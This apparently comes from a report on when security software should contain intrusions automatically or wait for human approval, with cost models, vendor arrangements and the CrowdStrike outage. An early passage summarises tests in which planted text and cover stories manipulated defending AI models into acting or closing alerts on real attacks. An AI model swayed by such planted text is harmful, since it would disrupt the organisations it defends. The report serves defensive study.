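Isolating a machine may also alert the intruder. An intruder who controls three machines and loses one knows that someone has noticed, and may start encrypting files from the other two. A person who spent a few minutes finding all three could cut them off together. This is a good argument for a short delay, but it is weaker against attackers as fast as the AI agents in the Argentine intrusion.

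Finally, automatic containment lets outsiders disrupt a company through its own defences if they can make innocent activity look malicious. Barnes expects attackers to try this by planting text in the material that a defending model has to read. In his tests, crude instructions rarely worked, but planted text that suited its context influenced the models' actions in 15 to 25 per cent of incidents. Canale tested whether an attacker could instead get the model to close an alert on a real attack. With up to eight attempts at a plausible cover story, a simulated attacker succeeded in 56 per cent of the cases that the weaker model had previously kept open. With up to four attempts against the stronger model, it succeeded in 17 per cent.

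### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

Vendors such as Microsoft already contain some attacks automatically, but detailed public accounts of a serious wrongful containment seem to be scarce. The best-documented failure of an automatic security change is the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, caused by a faulty update. It is relevant because a security product rapidly changed a very large number of machines and nobody could easily undo the result. However, the update was not a containment action, since the software was not responding to a falsely detected intrusion or isolating any machines. Kang and colleagues make the same distinction when they cite the outage.

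At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike sent new detection settings to its software on Windows computers. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one of the new settings used 21 values, but the software supplied only 20. The attempt to read the missing value crashed Windows. Earlier settings and tests had accepted any value in the 21st position, so the mismatch had never caused a fault. The program that checked new settings before release also expected 21 values, and it passed the update.

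CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then it had affected 8.5 million devices, according to Microsoft (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft Windows devices*).

The withdrawal protected machines that had not yet received the update, but many of the others crashed again before they could download the corrected file. CrowdStrike's *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) told customers to start each of these in a recovery mode and delete the faulty file by hand. A machine with an encrypted disk might also need a recovery key. According to TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers*, some organisations could not access their keys because of the outage. Ten days passed before CrowdStrike could report that about 99 per cent of its Windows installations were online again.

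In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) scanned the internet-facing systems of 2,232 US hospitals and detected disruption at 759. Of 1,098 affected services, 239 had a direct role in patient care, including access to health records and medical scans and the monitoring of unborn babies. Most hospital services recovered within six hours, but about 8 per cent took more than two days. Scans from outside cannot show what doctors and nurses worked around, and some services would have failed on any day. But connections to record systems failed 128 times on the day of the outage, against an average of 6 a day in the two weeks before.

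An approver would probably not have prevented the outage, because the update would have looked routine. It had passed its automatic checks, and CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) lists four earlier releases of the same type that had worked as intended.

A gradual release would have helped much more. CrowdStrike already tested new versions of the program on its own machines and then on early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The detection settings were not released in stages, presumably because they had to keep up with new threats. Afterwards the company promised to send them to a small group first and to give customers more control over when they arrived. The outage is therefore good evidence for limiting how far an automatic change can spread before anyone sees its effects, but it does little to support a sign-off delay.

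### Reversibility and reach

A rough measure of the harm from a wrongful containment is the number of machines it affects multiplied by the hours until they work again. Suppose software with a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 wrongly isolates 288 workstations in a month, and each is back after five minutes, for a total of 24 machine-hours. A single mistaken lockout of all 400 machines for six hours comes to 2,400 machine-hours, which by this measure is a hundred times the harm of the 288 smaller errors combined.

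Kang and colleagues build these properties into the permissions they propose. In their example, software may isolate individual machines that no live service depends on. Actions against production accounts need two approvers, and the software may never revoke credentials across the whole organisation. If it lacks current information about planned maintenance, it must ask a person even where it could normally act alone. Every automatic action also needs a rehearsed way to undo it or a fallback, and the software loses its authority if the rehearsal fails.

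A containment action can disrupt more than the machine it targets. Isolating a domain controller, for example, may prevent people across the company from logging in. *SENTINEL-RL* therefore tests a proposed containment on a simplified copy of the network to look for failures that would spread. The test can miss dependencies that the copy leaves out, so if nobody recorded that the Singapore office depends on a file server, isolating that server will look harmless.

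Reversibility is also easy to overstate. Kang and colleagues measure recovery from the moment someone starts the reversal, which leaves out the time before anyone notices the mistake. Reconnecting the file server might take one minute, but a wrongful isolation at 2:02 lasts nearly five hours if the manager sleeps until seven.

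## Calculating how long to wait for a person

The company may lose much of its network if it waits for the manager, while the Singapore office may lose a day's work if the file server is isolated without her. Which risk is worse depends partly on how soon she is likely to answer. Research on software office assistants offers one way to weigh them. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) worked out when a program should ask its user for a decision, how long it should wait, and when it should go ahead alone.

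### The Electric Elves

The three researchers ran into the problem in their own office. From June to December 2000, ten members of a research group at the University of Southern California used software assistants, each called Friday, as part of a project named Electric Elves. Friday rescheduled meetings when its user was running late, volunteered its user for presentations and ordered lunch. According to *Electric Elves* (2008), a retrospective on what went wrong, the project was meant to study how programs coordinate, and the question of how much each program should decide alone came up unexpectedly.

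The first version of Friday learned from its user's past answers which decisions to make itself and which to leave to the user. When it left a decision to the user, it waited indefinitely for an answer, as most of the agent harnesses in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* still do. If a user didn't say whether he was coming to a meeting, his colleagues waited in the meeting room without knowing.

The researchers then gave users five minutes to respond, after which Friday acted alone. This worked better, but there were still some dramatic failures. After one timeout, Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting, and after another it signed Tambe up for a presentation he did not want to give. It also cancelled his meeting with the division director, though the researchers blame that on a rule it had over-generalised from a few examples. One assistant postponed the same meeting almost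 50 times, five minutes at a time. It was applying a learned rule correctly, but the rule took no account of the nuisance to everyone else.

The fixed timeout gave Friday the decision regardless of how well Friday could make it. The five-minute limit also suited only some situations. Users took about five minutes on average to answer at their desks, but an hour with a handheld device and two days when deciding whether to give a presentation.

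### Transfer-of-control strategies

Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed rule with a "transfer-of-control strategy", a plan made in advance for who gets the decision, for how long, and what happens next. *H* stands for the human and *A* for the program, or agent. A number in brackets is a time limit in minutes, so *H*(5)*A* means "ask the human, wait five minutes, then act". *H* alone means asking and waiting indefinitely, and *A* alone means acting at once. A company that requires approval with no timeout is using *H*, and one that allows ten minutes to veto isolating the server is using *H*(10)*A*.

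Another symbol, *D*, stands for an action that gains time, such as postponing a meeting by 15 minutes. *HDA* means asking the user, postponing the meeting if no answer comes, and acting alone if there is still no answer.

The value of a strategy depends on four things. One is the quality of each party's decision, *Q*ₕ(*t*) for the human and *Q*ₐ(*t*) for the agent, which combines the chance of a mistake with its cost. Another is *P*(*t*), which describes how likely the human is to answer at each moment *t*. The wait cost *W*(*t*) is the harm done by having no decision until *t*. Finally, each action that buys time has a price and an effect on the wait cost. For *H*(5)*A*, which includes no such action, the expected utility is

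*EU* = ∫₀⁵ *P*(*t*) · [*Q*ₕ(*t*) − *W*(*t*)] *dt* + [1 − ∫₀⁵ *P*(*t*) *dt*] · [*Q*ₐ(5) − *W*(5)].

The first part covers every moment in the five minutes when the human might answer, and takes the value of her decision minus the loss from waiting for it. The second part takes the value of the agent's own decision minus the loss from waiting the full five minutes, and multiplies the result by the probability that she doesn't answer in time.

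Scerri and colleagues calculated the expected utility of four strategies for their own meetings, using rough estimates of these quantities.

| Situation | *A*: act at once | *H*: wait indefinitely | *HA*: ask, then act | *HDA*: ask, buy time, then act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user out of the department | 14.8 | −6 × 10⁷ | 31.4 | 28.0 |
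| Large meeting, user in the office | 14.6 | −7 × 10¹² | 30.74 | 30.65 |
| Large meeting, user out of the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The losses are absurdly large because the harm from waiting is assumed to grow exponentially, so the ranking of the strategies is more meaningful than the size of the losses. Waiting indefinitely is always worst. Asking first helps a lot when the user is at his desk, but adds nothing when he is away from a large meeting, because he is unlikely to answer before the delay does serious harm.

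The deployed system chose its strategy using a Markov decision process, a planning method that assigns probabilities and penalties to every situation that might arise and finds the best action in each. The assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings over the seven months, and with the new method they never repeated the failures listed above. These results are the researchers' own account of a system they built and used, and there was no comparison group.

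Some decisions didn't need the full planner. Friday also ran auctions for presentation slots, where conditions hardly changed from one auction to the next. Three lines of code implementing "ask, then act" would have closed the bidding within a few hours of when the planner did. Likewise, a company can probably use a fixed timeout for a class of containment actions if the costs and response times in that class are stable.

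### The break-even waiting time

Scerri and colleagues did not write about intrusions, so the following application to containment is the author's own, and its dollar figures are invented.

Let *p* be the probability that an alert is real, *L* the damage per minute that a real intruder does while the server stays connected, and *F* the damage done by disconnecting the server over a false alert. Suppose for now that the manager never makes a mistake and takes *τ* minutes to answer on average.

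If the software isolates the server at once, the company loses *F* whenever the alert is false, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*)*F*. If the software waits for her, a false alert costs nothing, but a real intruder has *τ* minutes on average to do damage, so the expected loss is *pLτ*. (The cost of isolating a server that really is compromised is the same either way and drops out.) Waiting therefore pays only if

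*τ* < (1 − *p*)*F* / (*pL*).

With *p* = 0.8, *F* = $100,000 and *L* = $10,000, the break-even waiting time is 2.5 minutes. With *p* = 0.99, it is 6 seconds, which is too short for anyone to read the alert. Waiting 39 minutes for the manager at *p* = 0.8 would be worthwhile only if a wrongful isolation cost more than $1.56 million.

It can be worth waiting longer for a person when the software is less uncertain. The break-even time is 10 minutes at *p* = 0.5, where uncertainty is highest, and 90 minutes at *p* = 0.1, where the alert is probably false and isolating the server without asking would usually be a mistake. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a system should defer to an expert when its own expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the cost of asking, which may not be when its uncertainty is highest.

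### When a timeout helps

Giving the manager ten minutes and then acting sounds like a sensible compromise. Under the simplest assumptions, however, it is never better than both of the alternatives. Suppose that the damage continues at a constant rate and that the manager is equally likely to answer in any minute, however long she has been silent. If answers arrive at a rate of *m* per minute, her mean response time is 1/*m*, and the expected loss with a timeout of *T* minutes is

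*pL*/*m* + *e*^(−*mT*) · [(1 − *p*)*F* − *pL*/*m*].

The timeout *T* appears only in *e*^(−*mT*), which falls from 1 towards 0 as *T* grows. If the expression in square brackets is positive, a longer timeout always reduces the loss, so the company should wait indefinitely. If it is negative, the company should act at once.

This is because ten minutes of silence change nothing that matters to the decision. At 2:12 the intruder is doing damage at the same rate as at 2:02, and the average remaining wait for the manager's answer is the same, so if waiting was right at 2:02, it is still right. Scerri and colleagues prove more generally that if the harm from waiting does not accelerate and the chance of an answer stays constant, an agent that has handed over a decision should never take it back.

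A finite timeout makes sense if the damage speeds up, as it does while an intrusion is spreading through a network. Suppose the damage per minute starts at *L* and grows at rate *r*, so that after *t* minutes it is *Le*^(*rt*). Waiting a little longer at that point costs *pLe*^(*rt*) per minute. It also brings an answer at rate *m*, and each answer saves the expected cost of a wrongful containment, (1 − *p*)*F*. The company should stop waiting when the cost catches up with the benefit, which happens at

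*T* = (1/*r*) ln[*m*(1 − *p*)*F* / (*pL*)].

If the quantity in square brackets is below 1, the cost exceeds the benefit from the start and the software should act at once.

An ambiguous alert on a more valuable server might have *p* = 0.5 and *F* = $200,000, with damage per minute, *L*, that starts at $1,000 and doubles every 10 minutes. If the manager takes 20 minutes to answer on average, the best timeout is 33 minutes, which gives her about an 81 per cent chance of answering before it expires.

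| Timeout | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| None: act at once | $100,000 |
| 5 minutes | $81,000 |
| 20 minutes | $49,000 |
| 33 minutes | $42,000 |
| 45 minutes | $46,000 |
| 1 hour | $62,000 |
| 2 hours | $237,000 |

Any timeout between 20 and 45 minutes comes within about 16 per cent of the best result, so the company does not need very precise estimates. A five-minute limit gives up most of the benefit of asking. Waiting indefinitely is disastrous, because the damage doubles faster than the probability that nobody has replied halves.

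The other reason for a finite timeout is that an answer can become less likely as the silence continues. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the manager can hear her phone, in which case she answers in five minutes on average, and a 20 per cent chance that she left it in the car and won't answer until morning. With constant damage of $1,000 a minute, *p* = 0.8 and *F* = $100,000, the software should stop waiting after about 14 minutes, when the probability that she can hear the phone has fallen to 20 per cent. Direct evidence of whether anyone is there is more useful than silence. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* distinguishes work that somebody is watching from work that nobody is watching, and if the software can detect that nobody is there, it has little reason to wait.

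The break-even time can also mislead when damage stops on its own. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* notes that ransomware may finish encrypting in under five minutes, while other intruders spread for days. Suppose the ransomware does $10,000 of damage a minute for five minutes and then has nothing left to encrypt. At *p* = 0.5 and *F* = $100,000, the expected damage from waiting is at most $25,000, even if the manager never answers, while isolating the server at once has an expected cost of $50,000. Waiting is therefore cheaper even if the mean response takes 20 minutes, although the break-even time is only 10 minutes. Scerri and colleagues allow for this by including a deadline after which no further wait costs accrue.

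### A manager who makes mistakes

These figures assume that the manager recognises every false alert. If she catches only a fraction *c* of them, asking her prevents only that fraction of wrongful containments, and the break-even time becomes *c*(1 − *p*)*F* / (*pL*). If she catches 5 per cent, the break-even time falls from 2.5 minutes to 7.5 seconds, and waiting for her would bring almost no benefit.

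The five per cent figure is invented and may be too harsh. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment with AI agents that tried to do more than their users wanted. One group of users approved 40.3 per cent of the excessive actions they saw in permission prompts, and another approved 66.8 per cent. If those rates carried over to containment, the 2.5-minute wait would fall to about 90 seconds for the first group and 50 for the second. In the survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 20.6 per cent of software practitioners said they approve requests by default. They would catch almost nothing, so no wait for them would be worthwhile.

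The manager may also reject a correct proposal. Suppose she catches every false alert but wrongly dismisses 5 per cent of real ones, and each dismissal gives the intruder another hour to do damage at $10,000 a minute. Those dismissals add an average of three minutes' delay per real alert. Since the break-even time was 2.5 minutes, asking her would lose money even if she answered instantly.

Asking the manager helps only because the manager may know or notice something the software does not. The off-switch game, a theoretical model of machines that accept interruption, is based on the same idea.

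### Several requests for one person

The manager's response time also depends on how many other requests she has. If each takes her five minutes and six are already waiting, a seventh will wait half an hour before she opens it. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies language models that can pass a question to a human expert with a queue. The best rule weighs the expected harm from the model's error against the cost of the expert's review plus the extra delay to later questions. Whether an alert should go to a person may therefore depend on how busy that person is.

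*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) extends the problem to several agents that share one person who is only sometimes available. It proves that no rule that treats each agent's situation separately is optimal. In its simulations, a method that estimates how much each pair of tasks delays the other lowered the cost by an average of 18 to 31 per cent compared with three common rules for deciding when to ask. The model assumes that the person's answers are always right, so it concerns only timing.

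When only a person can settle the requests and each takes equally long, the manager should start with the one whose delay costs most per minute. For containment, that cost is *pL*. Suppose one alert has a 90 per cent chance of being real and threatens $1,000 of damage a minute, and another has a 20 per cent chance and threatens $10,000. The expected damage is $900 a minute for the first and $2,000 for the second. If each takes five minutes, answering the second first results in total expected damage of $19,000, compared with $24,500 if the queue is sorted by the software's confidence.

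Wang and colleagues also let an agent keep working while its question is pending, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. Containment software could do the same by searching the maintenance calendar while the manager's phone rings. If it finds that a colleague had planned to move thousands of files that night, the manager no longer needs to respond.

Asking two people at once can also shorten the wait, though Scerri and colleagues leave this out of their model. If the manager's deputy also takes 20 minutes on average and the two respond independently, the first answer arrives after 10 minutes on average. In the example with the 33-minute timeout, this cuts the lowest expected loss from $42,000 to about $13,000. The gain is smaller if both are likely to be asleep.

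### Slowing the intruder while the manager decides

In containment, the software can do something like postponing a meeting by taking a reversible step that causes little disruption and limits the damage until the manager answers. It might stop the file server from opening connections to other machines but let the Singapore office keep using its files. An intruder could still encrypt the server's files, but would find it much harder to spread to other machines.

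*Automated Response Using System-Call Delays* (Somayaji and Forrest, 2000) describes pH, a system built on this principle. A system call is a program's request to the operating system, such as to open a file or start another program. pH learned which short patterns of calls were normal for each program. If a program had recently made unusual calls, pH delayed every call it made, and the delay doubled with each unusual call among the last 128. With the paper's settings, four unusual calls meant a delay of 0.64 seconds per call, and twelve would have meant nearly three minutes. A single false alarm therefore caused a barely noticeable delay, but a program that kept making unusual calls slowed almost to a halt.

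One attack, through a mail program, produced delays of at least two hours. Somayaji and Forrest suggest automatically killing any program that has been delayed for, say, 30 minutes. In the notation above, that strategy would be *DH*(30)*A*, which means slowing the program, giving a person 30 minutes, then acting. In two other attacks, the delays slowed the intruder but did not keep him out, and pH could stop him only by refusing to let the affected program start another program. pH could also cause wrongful containment, since delaying the program that controls the display could freeze a user's whole session.

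A partial restriction can greatly increase the break-even time. In the example with *p* = 0.8, *F* = $100,000 and *L* = $10,000, if a partial restriction costs $2,000 in disruption and cuts the damage to a tenth, the expected loss from restricting the server and waiting *τ* minutes is $2,000 + $800*τ*, against $20,000 for isolating it at once. The break-even time rises from 2.5 minutes to 22.5, so it becomes worth waiting for a manager who takes 20 minutes on average, but not for one who takes 39.

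If damage is growing, a partial restriction also lengthens the best timeout. In the example with the 33-minute timeout, either cutting the initial damage to a tenth or halving the rate of growth would extend the timeout to 66 minutes. The company needs to know which effect its restriction has, because blocking connections to other machines may slow the spread without reducing the damage on the server itself.

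Gaining more time for a person to answer isn't always worth the cost. Scerri and colleagues show that it helps most when the person is neither very likely nor very unlikely to answer. In the $2,000 example, the restriction costs more than it saves if the manager answers within about 17 seconds. If she never answers, the company pays for the restriction and still has to isolate the server.

Repeated extensions also need a limit, or the software may keep extending, as Friday did with its 50 postponements. Repeatedly renewing a "temporary" restriction would leave the Singapore office half-connected all day without anyone deciding that it should be. The later version of Friday penalized each successive delay more heavily, which effectively ruled out a fourth.

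### Where the calculation can mislead

The formula needs a reliable value of *p*, which may be hard to get. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, about 88 per cent of isolations were correct when the software required a confidence of 0.8, and only about 91 per cent when it required 0.95. With *F* = $100,000 and *L* = $10,000, the break-even time would be 32 seconds if the true probability were 0.95, but it is 61 seconds at the measured rate.

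The base rate of attacks matters far more. Those measurements come from a simulation with dozens of attacks a day. At one attack a week, there would be about 60 wrongful isolations for each correct one, and the break-even time would be ten hours. Tests in which every incident contains a real attack have the same weakness. Barnes found 0.42 to 0.44 wrong containment actions for each correct one, which would give a break-even time of just over four minutes, but that ratio is a poor guide to nights with no intruder.

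A company can make this decision without knowing the exact value of *p*, because the condition for acting at once can also be written as *p* > *F* / (*F* + *Lτ*). With the same costs and a mean response of 20 minutes, the threshold is one third, so the company only needs to know whether more than a third of the alerts of a given type are real. It can learn this by recording how many past alerts of each type were real. This works for common types of alert, but for a rare type with three past cases, the estimate will be little better than a guess.

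Heavy-tailed losses, where a few extreme cases account for much of the total, are harder to deal with. Suppose 99 in 100 wrongful isolations cost $100,000 and one costs $10 million because it stops a service that customers depend on. The average is then $199,000, which nearly doubles the break-even time. A company with 50 wrongful isolations would have about a 60 per cent chance of never having seen a $10 million case, and it would then estimate *F* at about half its true value. *L* is hard to estimate for the same reason, since most intrusions are minor and a few ruin the victim.

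Even a correct average loss may be the wrong basis for deciding how long to wait, because a company that could survive a hundred losses of $100,000 might not survive one of $10 million. Limiting the largest losses protects the company more than estimating them does. It can limit the damage from waiting by keeping tested backups that an intruder can't reach, and the damage from acting by not allowing its most critical systems to be isolated automatically.

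Attackers also respond to the policy. If they learn that the software acts after 33 minutes of silence, they will try to finish in 30. They can attack at 2 a.m. on a holiday, so the company should measure how long the manager takes to respond at the worst times rather than use her average over all alerts. They can set off harmless alerts first to fill her queue. If false alarms trigger automatic isolation, attackers can provoke them deliberately, and Somayaji and Forrest acknowledge that someone could use pH's delays in this way to disrupt a harmless program. In all these cases *p*, *m* and *F* depend partly on the attacker's choices, so a timeout that was optimal against last year's intrusions may work poorly once attackers know about it.

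Finally, the formula has no term for accountability. A hospital may want a named person to decide whether to disconnect a patient monitor even if software would make fewer mistakes. Scerri and colleagues encountered a mild version of this problem with the Electric Elves, whose users wanted to make some decisions themselves regardless of the calculation's result. The researchers let users forbid particular actions, such as moving a meeting to lunchtime, or require the Friday agent to ask them in particular circumstances. The planner then maximised expected utility among the strategies that met these constraints.

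A company can likewise treat required approval as a constraint on the calculation and work out what it costs. With *p* = 0.8, *F* = $100,000, *L* = $10,000 and a 39-minute response, requiring the manager's approval adds $292,000 to the expected loss from each alert. The company might still think that worth paying for a few systems, but it would have to justify it on grounds other than expected loss.

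## How security teams assign authority to act

Costs and probabilities are hard to estimate during an intrusion, so a company has to settle in advance which actions its software may take alone and who decides on the others. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current NIST guidance, recommends documenting these roles in the organisation's policies, including who may disconnect or shut down equipment. In practice, a product's settings or a contract with an outside provider may determine much of this, and the manager may never have read either.

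### Four working arrangements

With *notify only*, the software or an outside provider alerts the manager to the intrusion, and she alone has the authority to respond. If she doesn't answer, the server stays connected. This suits a new detector whose error rate nobody knows yet, because its mistakes only take up her attention. It also suits equipment that only its operators understand well enough to work on.

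*Approve first* also leaves the authority with her, and if she doesn't respond, the result is usually the same. It saves time once she is awake, since the software has already prepared the isolation and she can start it with one tap instead of looking for a laptop. It suits actions that would do great harm if mistaken but can wait an hour, such as resetting every password in the company because of a theft last month.

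With *act unless vetoed*, the manager can cancel the isolation until the veto window closes. If she doesn't, authority passes to the software, which takes the server offline. This works well when she often knows something the software doesn't and waiting for her approval would let the damage grow. But it depends on her receiving the notice, and if she is asleep, a ten-minute veto window only delays the isolation and gives the intruder more time.

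Under *act and then report*, the software isolates the machine at once, and the manager can only reverse the decision afterward. If she doesn't respond, the machine stays isolated. This arrangement suits actions that affect few people and are easy to undo, such as isolating one laptop.

These arrangements correspond roughly to levels 4 to 7 of Sheridan's scale. A company can use all of them at once for different actions, and it can switch between them when nobody answers.

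### A managed service that telephones first

Companies without a night shift often pay an outside firm to watch their alerts and respond to them, a service known as managed detection and response. Sophos' *MDR threat response* describes three modes for customers of one such service. In Notify Only mode, Sophos' analysts report what they see and do a limited investigation, but cannot contain anything. Sophos advises against using this mode for long. In Collaborate mode, the analysts investigate but need written authorisation from the customer before they act. In Authorize mode, they contain the intrusion and then tell the customer what they did.

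When a customer chooses Authorize, a person still makes the decision, but that person is a Sophos analyst who is awake and knows less about the business. The analyst can probably recognise ransomware faster than the manager can, but is unlikely to know that one of the manager's colleagues planned to move thousands of files that night.

Customers in Collaborate mode can also tick a box that lets Sophos analysts act as they would in Authorize mode if Sophos tries to phone every contact on the customer's list and nobody acknowledges. If the box is not ticked, the analysts must keep waiting for consent. Sophos gives the example of a customer who is on holiday without a laptop during a ransomware attack and only has to give permission, but this still depends on the customer answering the phone.

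The documentation doesn't specify the length of this timeout. If Sophos calls the contacts one after another and spends two minutes on each, a list of three names delays containment by six minutes when nobody answers, and a list of ten by twenty. A longer list makes it more likely that somebody will answer but can also add delay, so the company should list the people who pick up at night rather than everyone with a senior title.

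The option also depends on whether anyone acknowledges the call, not on whether anyone makes a decision. If the manager answers, promises to look into it and falls back asleep, the option, read literally, no longer applies, and Sophos still needs her written consent. A company that relies on this arrangement should agree on a second time limit, for the decision itself.

### Software that acts first

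Microsoft's automatic attack disruption, a feature of its Defender security products, acts without waiting for human approval. According to Microsoft, the software combines signals from computers, accounts, email and cloud applications into one incident, identifies the machines and accounts the attacker is using, and contains them. It can disable an account or block a device from communicating with other devices.

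In 2023 Microsoft said the feature was on by default and worked even when the customer's security team was offline. A customer who has never thought about approval may therefore have already given the software authority to act by leaving a setting unchanged, perhaps years before the intrusion.

Microsoft illustrates the software's speed with a case at QNET, a direct-selling company where a user opened a malicious file. The software isolated the computer without human approval 128 seconds after the first detection. It spent 102 of those seconds, about four fifths, connecting the alerts and choosing a response, then 14 starting the response and 12 carrying it out.

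This is one success that Microsoft chose to publish, and the 128 seconds exclude the time before detection. According to Microsoft's timeline, the user opened the file between 08:30 and 09:22, so the attacker could have had up to 53 minutes before the alert at 09:23. Elsewhere, the same account gives the opening time as 09:23. In an older article, Microsoft reported halting ransomware attacks in an average of three minutes.

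According to Microsoft's documentation, the software takes containment actions at a confidence of 99 per cent or higher. Microsoft defines confidence as precision, the share of detections that are real, so if the figure is right, at most one detection in a hundred is false. Precision is more useful to a customer than a low false-alarm rate because precision measured on live systems already reflects how rare attacks are, the difficulty Axelsson identified.

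The older article gives a confidence above 99.99 per cent but doesn't define it. It also reports that Microsoft disrupts 35,000 ransomware incidents a month. At that volume, 99 per cent precision would mean about 350 false detections a month across all customers, compared with three or four at 99.99 per cent.

Both figures come from Microsoft, which also decides which detections count as real. An average over all customers may also overstate how well the software would perform at a company with few attacks and unusual maintenance habits. This kind of precision also seems to measure only whether the attack was real, not whether every machine the software contained was part of it. In Barnes's tests, the models found the real attack whenever they acted, but they often also contained something that wasn't part of it.

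Even so, acting first is reasonable for an ordinary laptop if the precision is close to 99 per cent. In the earlier example, that probability gave a break-even waiting time of six seconds. Microsoft also runs new detectors in an audit mode before broad release, then deploys them gradually. CrowdStrike's detection settings lacked this precaution in July 2024.

### Exclusions and undo

Microsoft limits what the software can do to important machines. Full isolation, which the documentation still lists as a preview feature, covers only workstations. trackr.live's *Defender’s Auto-Isolate Preview* explains that on domain controllers, DNS servers and DHCP servers, the software blocks only particular kinds of traffic and leaves essential functions running. Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Boosts Security with New AI Attack Disruption Capabilities* notes that attackers often target these machines,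 but that isolating them can disrupt the whole business.

The software would therefore not fully isolate the company's file server. But it could still apply the action that Microsoft calls "device contain", which blocks communication between the server and other devices. This might affect the Singapore office in much the same way as full isolation.

Microsoft lets customers exempt particular accounts, groups of devices and network addresses from automatic attack disruption but recommends against it, according to *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption*. To turn the feature off entirely, a customer has to open a support case and explain why.

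The manager could easily misread the automation settings for device groups. They range from "full" automation through several "semi" levels to no automated response, and one semi level requires approval for all remediation. But Microsoft explained in its 2024 configuration instructions that attack disruption still acts without manual approval at the semi levels, and that only "no automated response" excludes a group. If that still holds, a manager who chose the approval setting would wrongly believe that attack disruption needed her approval. Her only options would be to let it act without approval or to exclude the group from it.

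The customer's security team can undo every automatic action. Isolation also ends by itself after a set period, as iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* reports. The expiry limits the harm from a mistaken isolation that nobody reviews, but it could also return a compromised laptop to the network before anyone investigates. A company that lets software isolate machines at night therefore still needs someone to examine them before the period ends.

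### Matching authority to the action

The right arrangement depends on how hard an action is to undo and how many people it affects. Sophos publishes a list of the actions its analysts can take. Many have an opposite, such as isolate and un-isolate, block and unblock, or disable and enable, but others, such as deleting a file or ending a session, do not. The table below applies these criteria to six common actions. The last column is a judgement based on the Sophos and Microsoft arrangements and on Ghanem's framework, and companies differ.

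| Action | Undoing it | Who it can affect | Usual authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking an outside address | Unblock it or let the block expire | Usually few people, but many if a business partner uses the address | Software, with a list of addresses it may not block |
| Ending a login session | Impossible, but the user can log in again | One user, who may lose unsaved work | Software |
| Disabling an account | Re-enable it | One person, or every program that relies on the account | Software for ordinary accounts, often a person for accounts that services use |
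| Isolating a laptop | Reconnect it | One employee | Software, which reports afterwards |
| Isolating a production server | Reconnect it, though interrupted work may be lost | Everyone who depends on the server | A person, or software within narrow limits |
| Shutting down an industrial process | Restart it, which can take days | The plant, its customers and possibly people nearby | Plant operators or senior management |

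Whether an action is reserved for a person should depend on how hard it is to get back to normal afterward, rather than on whether the action can be undone. For example, nobody can restore a session once the software has ended it, but the user only has to log in again, so reserving that action for a person would make little sense.

The table also lists each action as if it happened only once. Isolating one laptop disrupts little, but isolating 200 in an hour shuts down the company almost as surely as isolating the server. Permission to isolate laptops should therefore include a maximum number, beyond which the software needs human approval. Ghanem attaches both rate limits and automatic expiry to the permission to block addresses.

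### Factories and hospitals

Isolating an office computer stops both the intruder and the work done on it, but isolating a factory computer may stop neither the attack nor the machinery. If software isolates the computer that controls a boiler, the boiler stays hot, and the operators may lose their readings and their means of adjusting it. If an intruder has already changed the controller's instructions, the controller will keep running them after it is disconnected from the network.

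Shutting the process down abruptly can damage equipment, and the right way to stop it may depend on the stage it has reached. For example, stopping a pump is harmless while a tank is empty but may be dangerous while the pump is cooling a reaction. Security software normally lacks this information, so it cannot put the plant into a safe state unless the plant's engineers have worked out what that state is.

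Hospitals have a similar problem. When security software isolates a patient monitor from the network, the monitor may keep displaying a heart rate beside the bed but stop sending alarms to the nurses' station. A nurse who knows about the isolation can stay with the patient. If the software isolates the monitor first and reports to the security team afterwards, the nurse may be the last to find out.

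The security manager should therefore not approve such an action alone. She can judge evidence of an intruder, but the plant operator or nurse knows what the machine is doing at that moment. Nelson and colleagues likewise point out that the owners of affected systems may have valuable insight into response priorities. But a decision that needs two people takes longer, and waiting isn't safe either. In one example incident from Nelson and colleagues, an attacker uses stolen credentials to make industrial control systems shut down or destroy physical equipment.

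A company can save time by letting software disconnect networks automatically where doing so is less dangerous. If a plant can run for a day without the office network, the company can let software cut the link between them at the first sign of an intruder on the office side, and leave everything inside the plant to the operators. This works only if the company has tested whether the plant can run without that link.

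Ghanem would let software advise but not act when it interprets unusual behaviour in a control system and an attacker may have influenced its baseline for normal behaviour. If the software could act on its own, the attacker might be able to choose what it shuts down.

### What official guidance asks for

NIST gives organisations the most freedom. Its Cybersecurity Framework, on which Nelson and colleagues base their advice, includes the outcome "Incidents are contained" but does not prescribe a method. Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider automatic containment, such as moving a compromised computer to an isolated network. They also suggest considering whether internet and cloud providers may act automatically on the organisation's behalf, for example against a large flood of hostile traffic.

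They label each item as a recommendation, which an organisation should follow, or a consideration, which it should think about. Automatic containment is a consideration. The recommendation is that incident handlers be able to choose and carry out containment by hand, "instead of or in addition to" automated measures. This does not require handlers to approve what the software does. An organisation therefore follows the advice if it does everything manually, or if it automates heavily but lets its staff step in.

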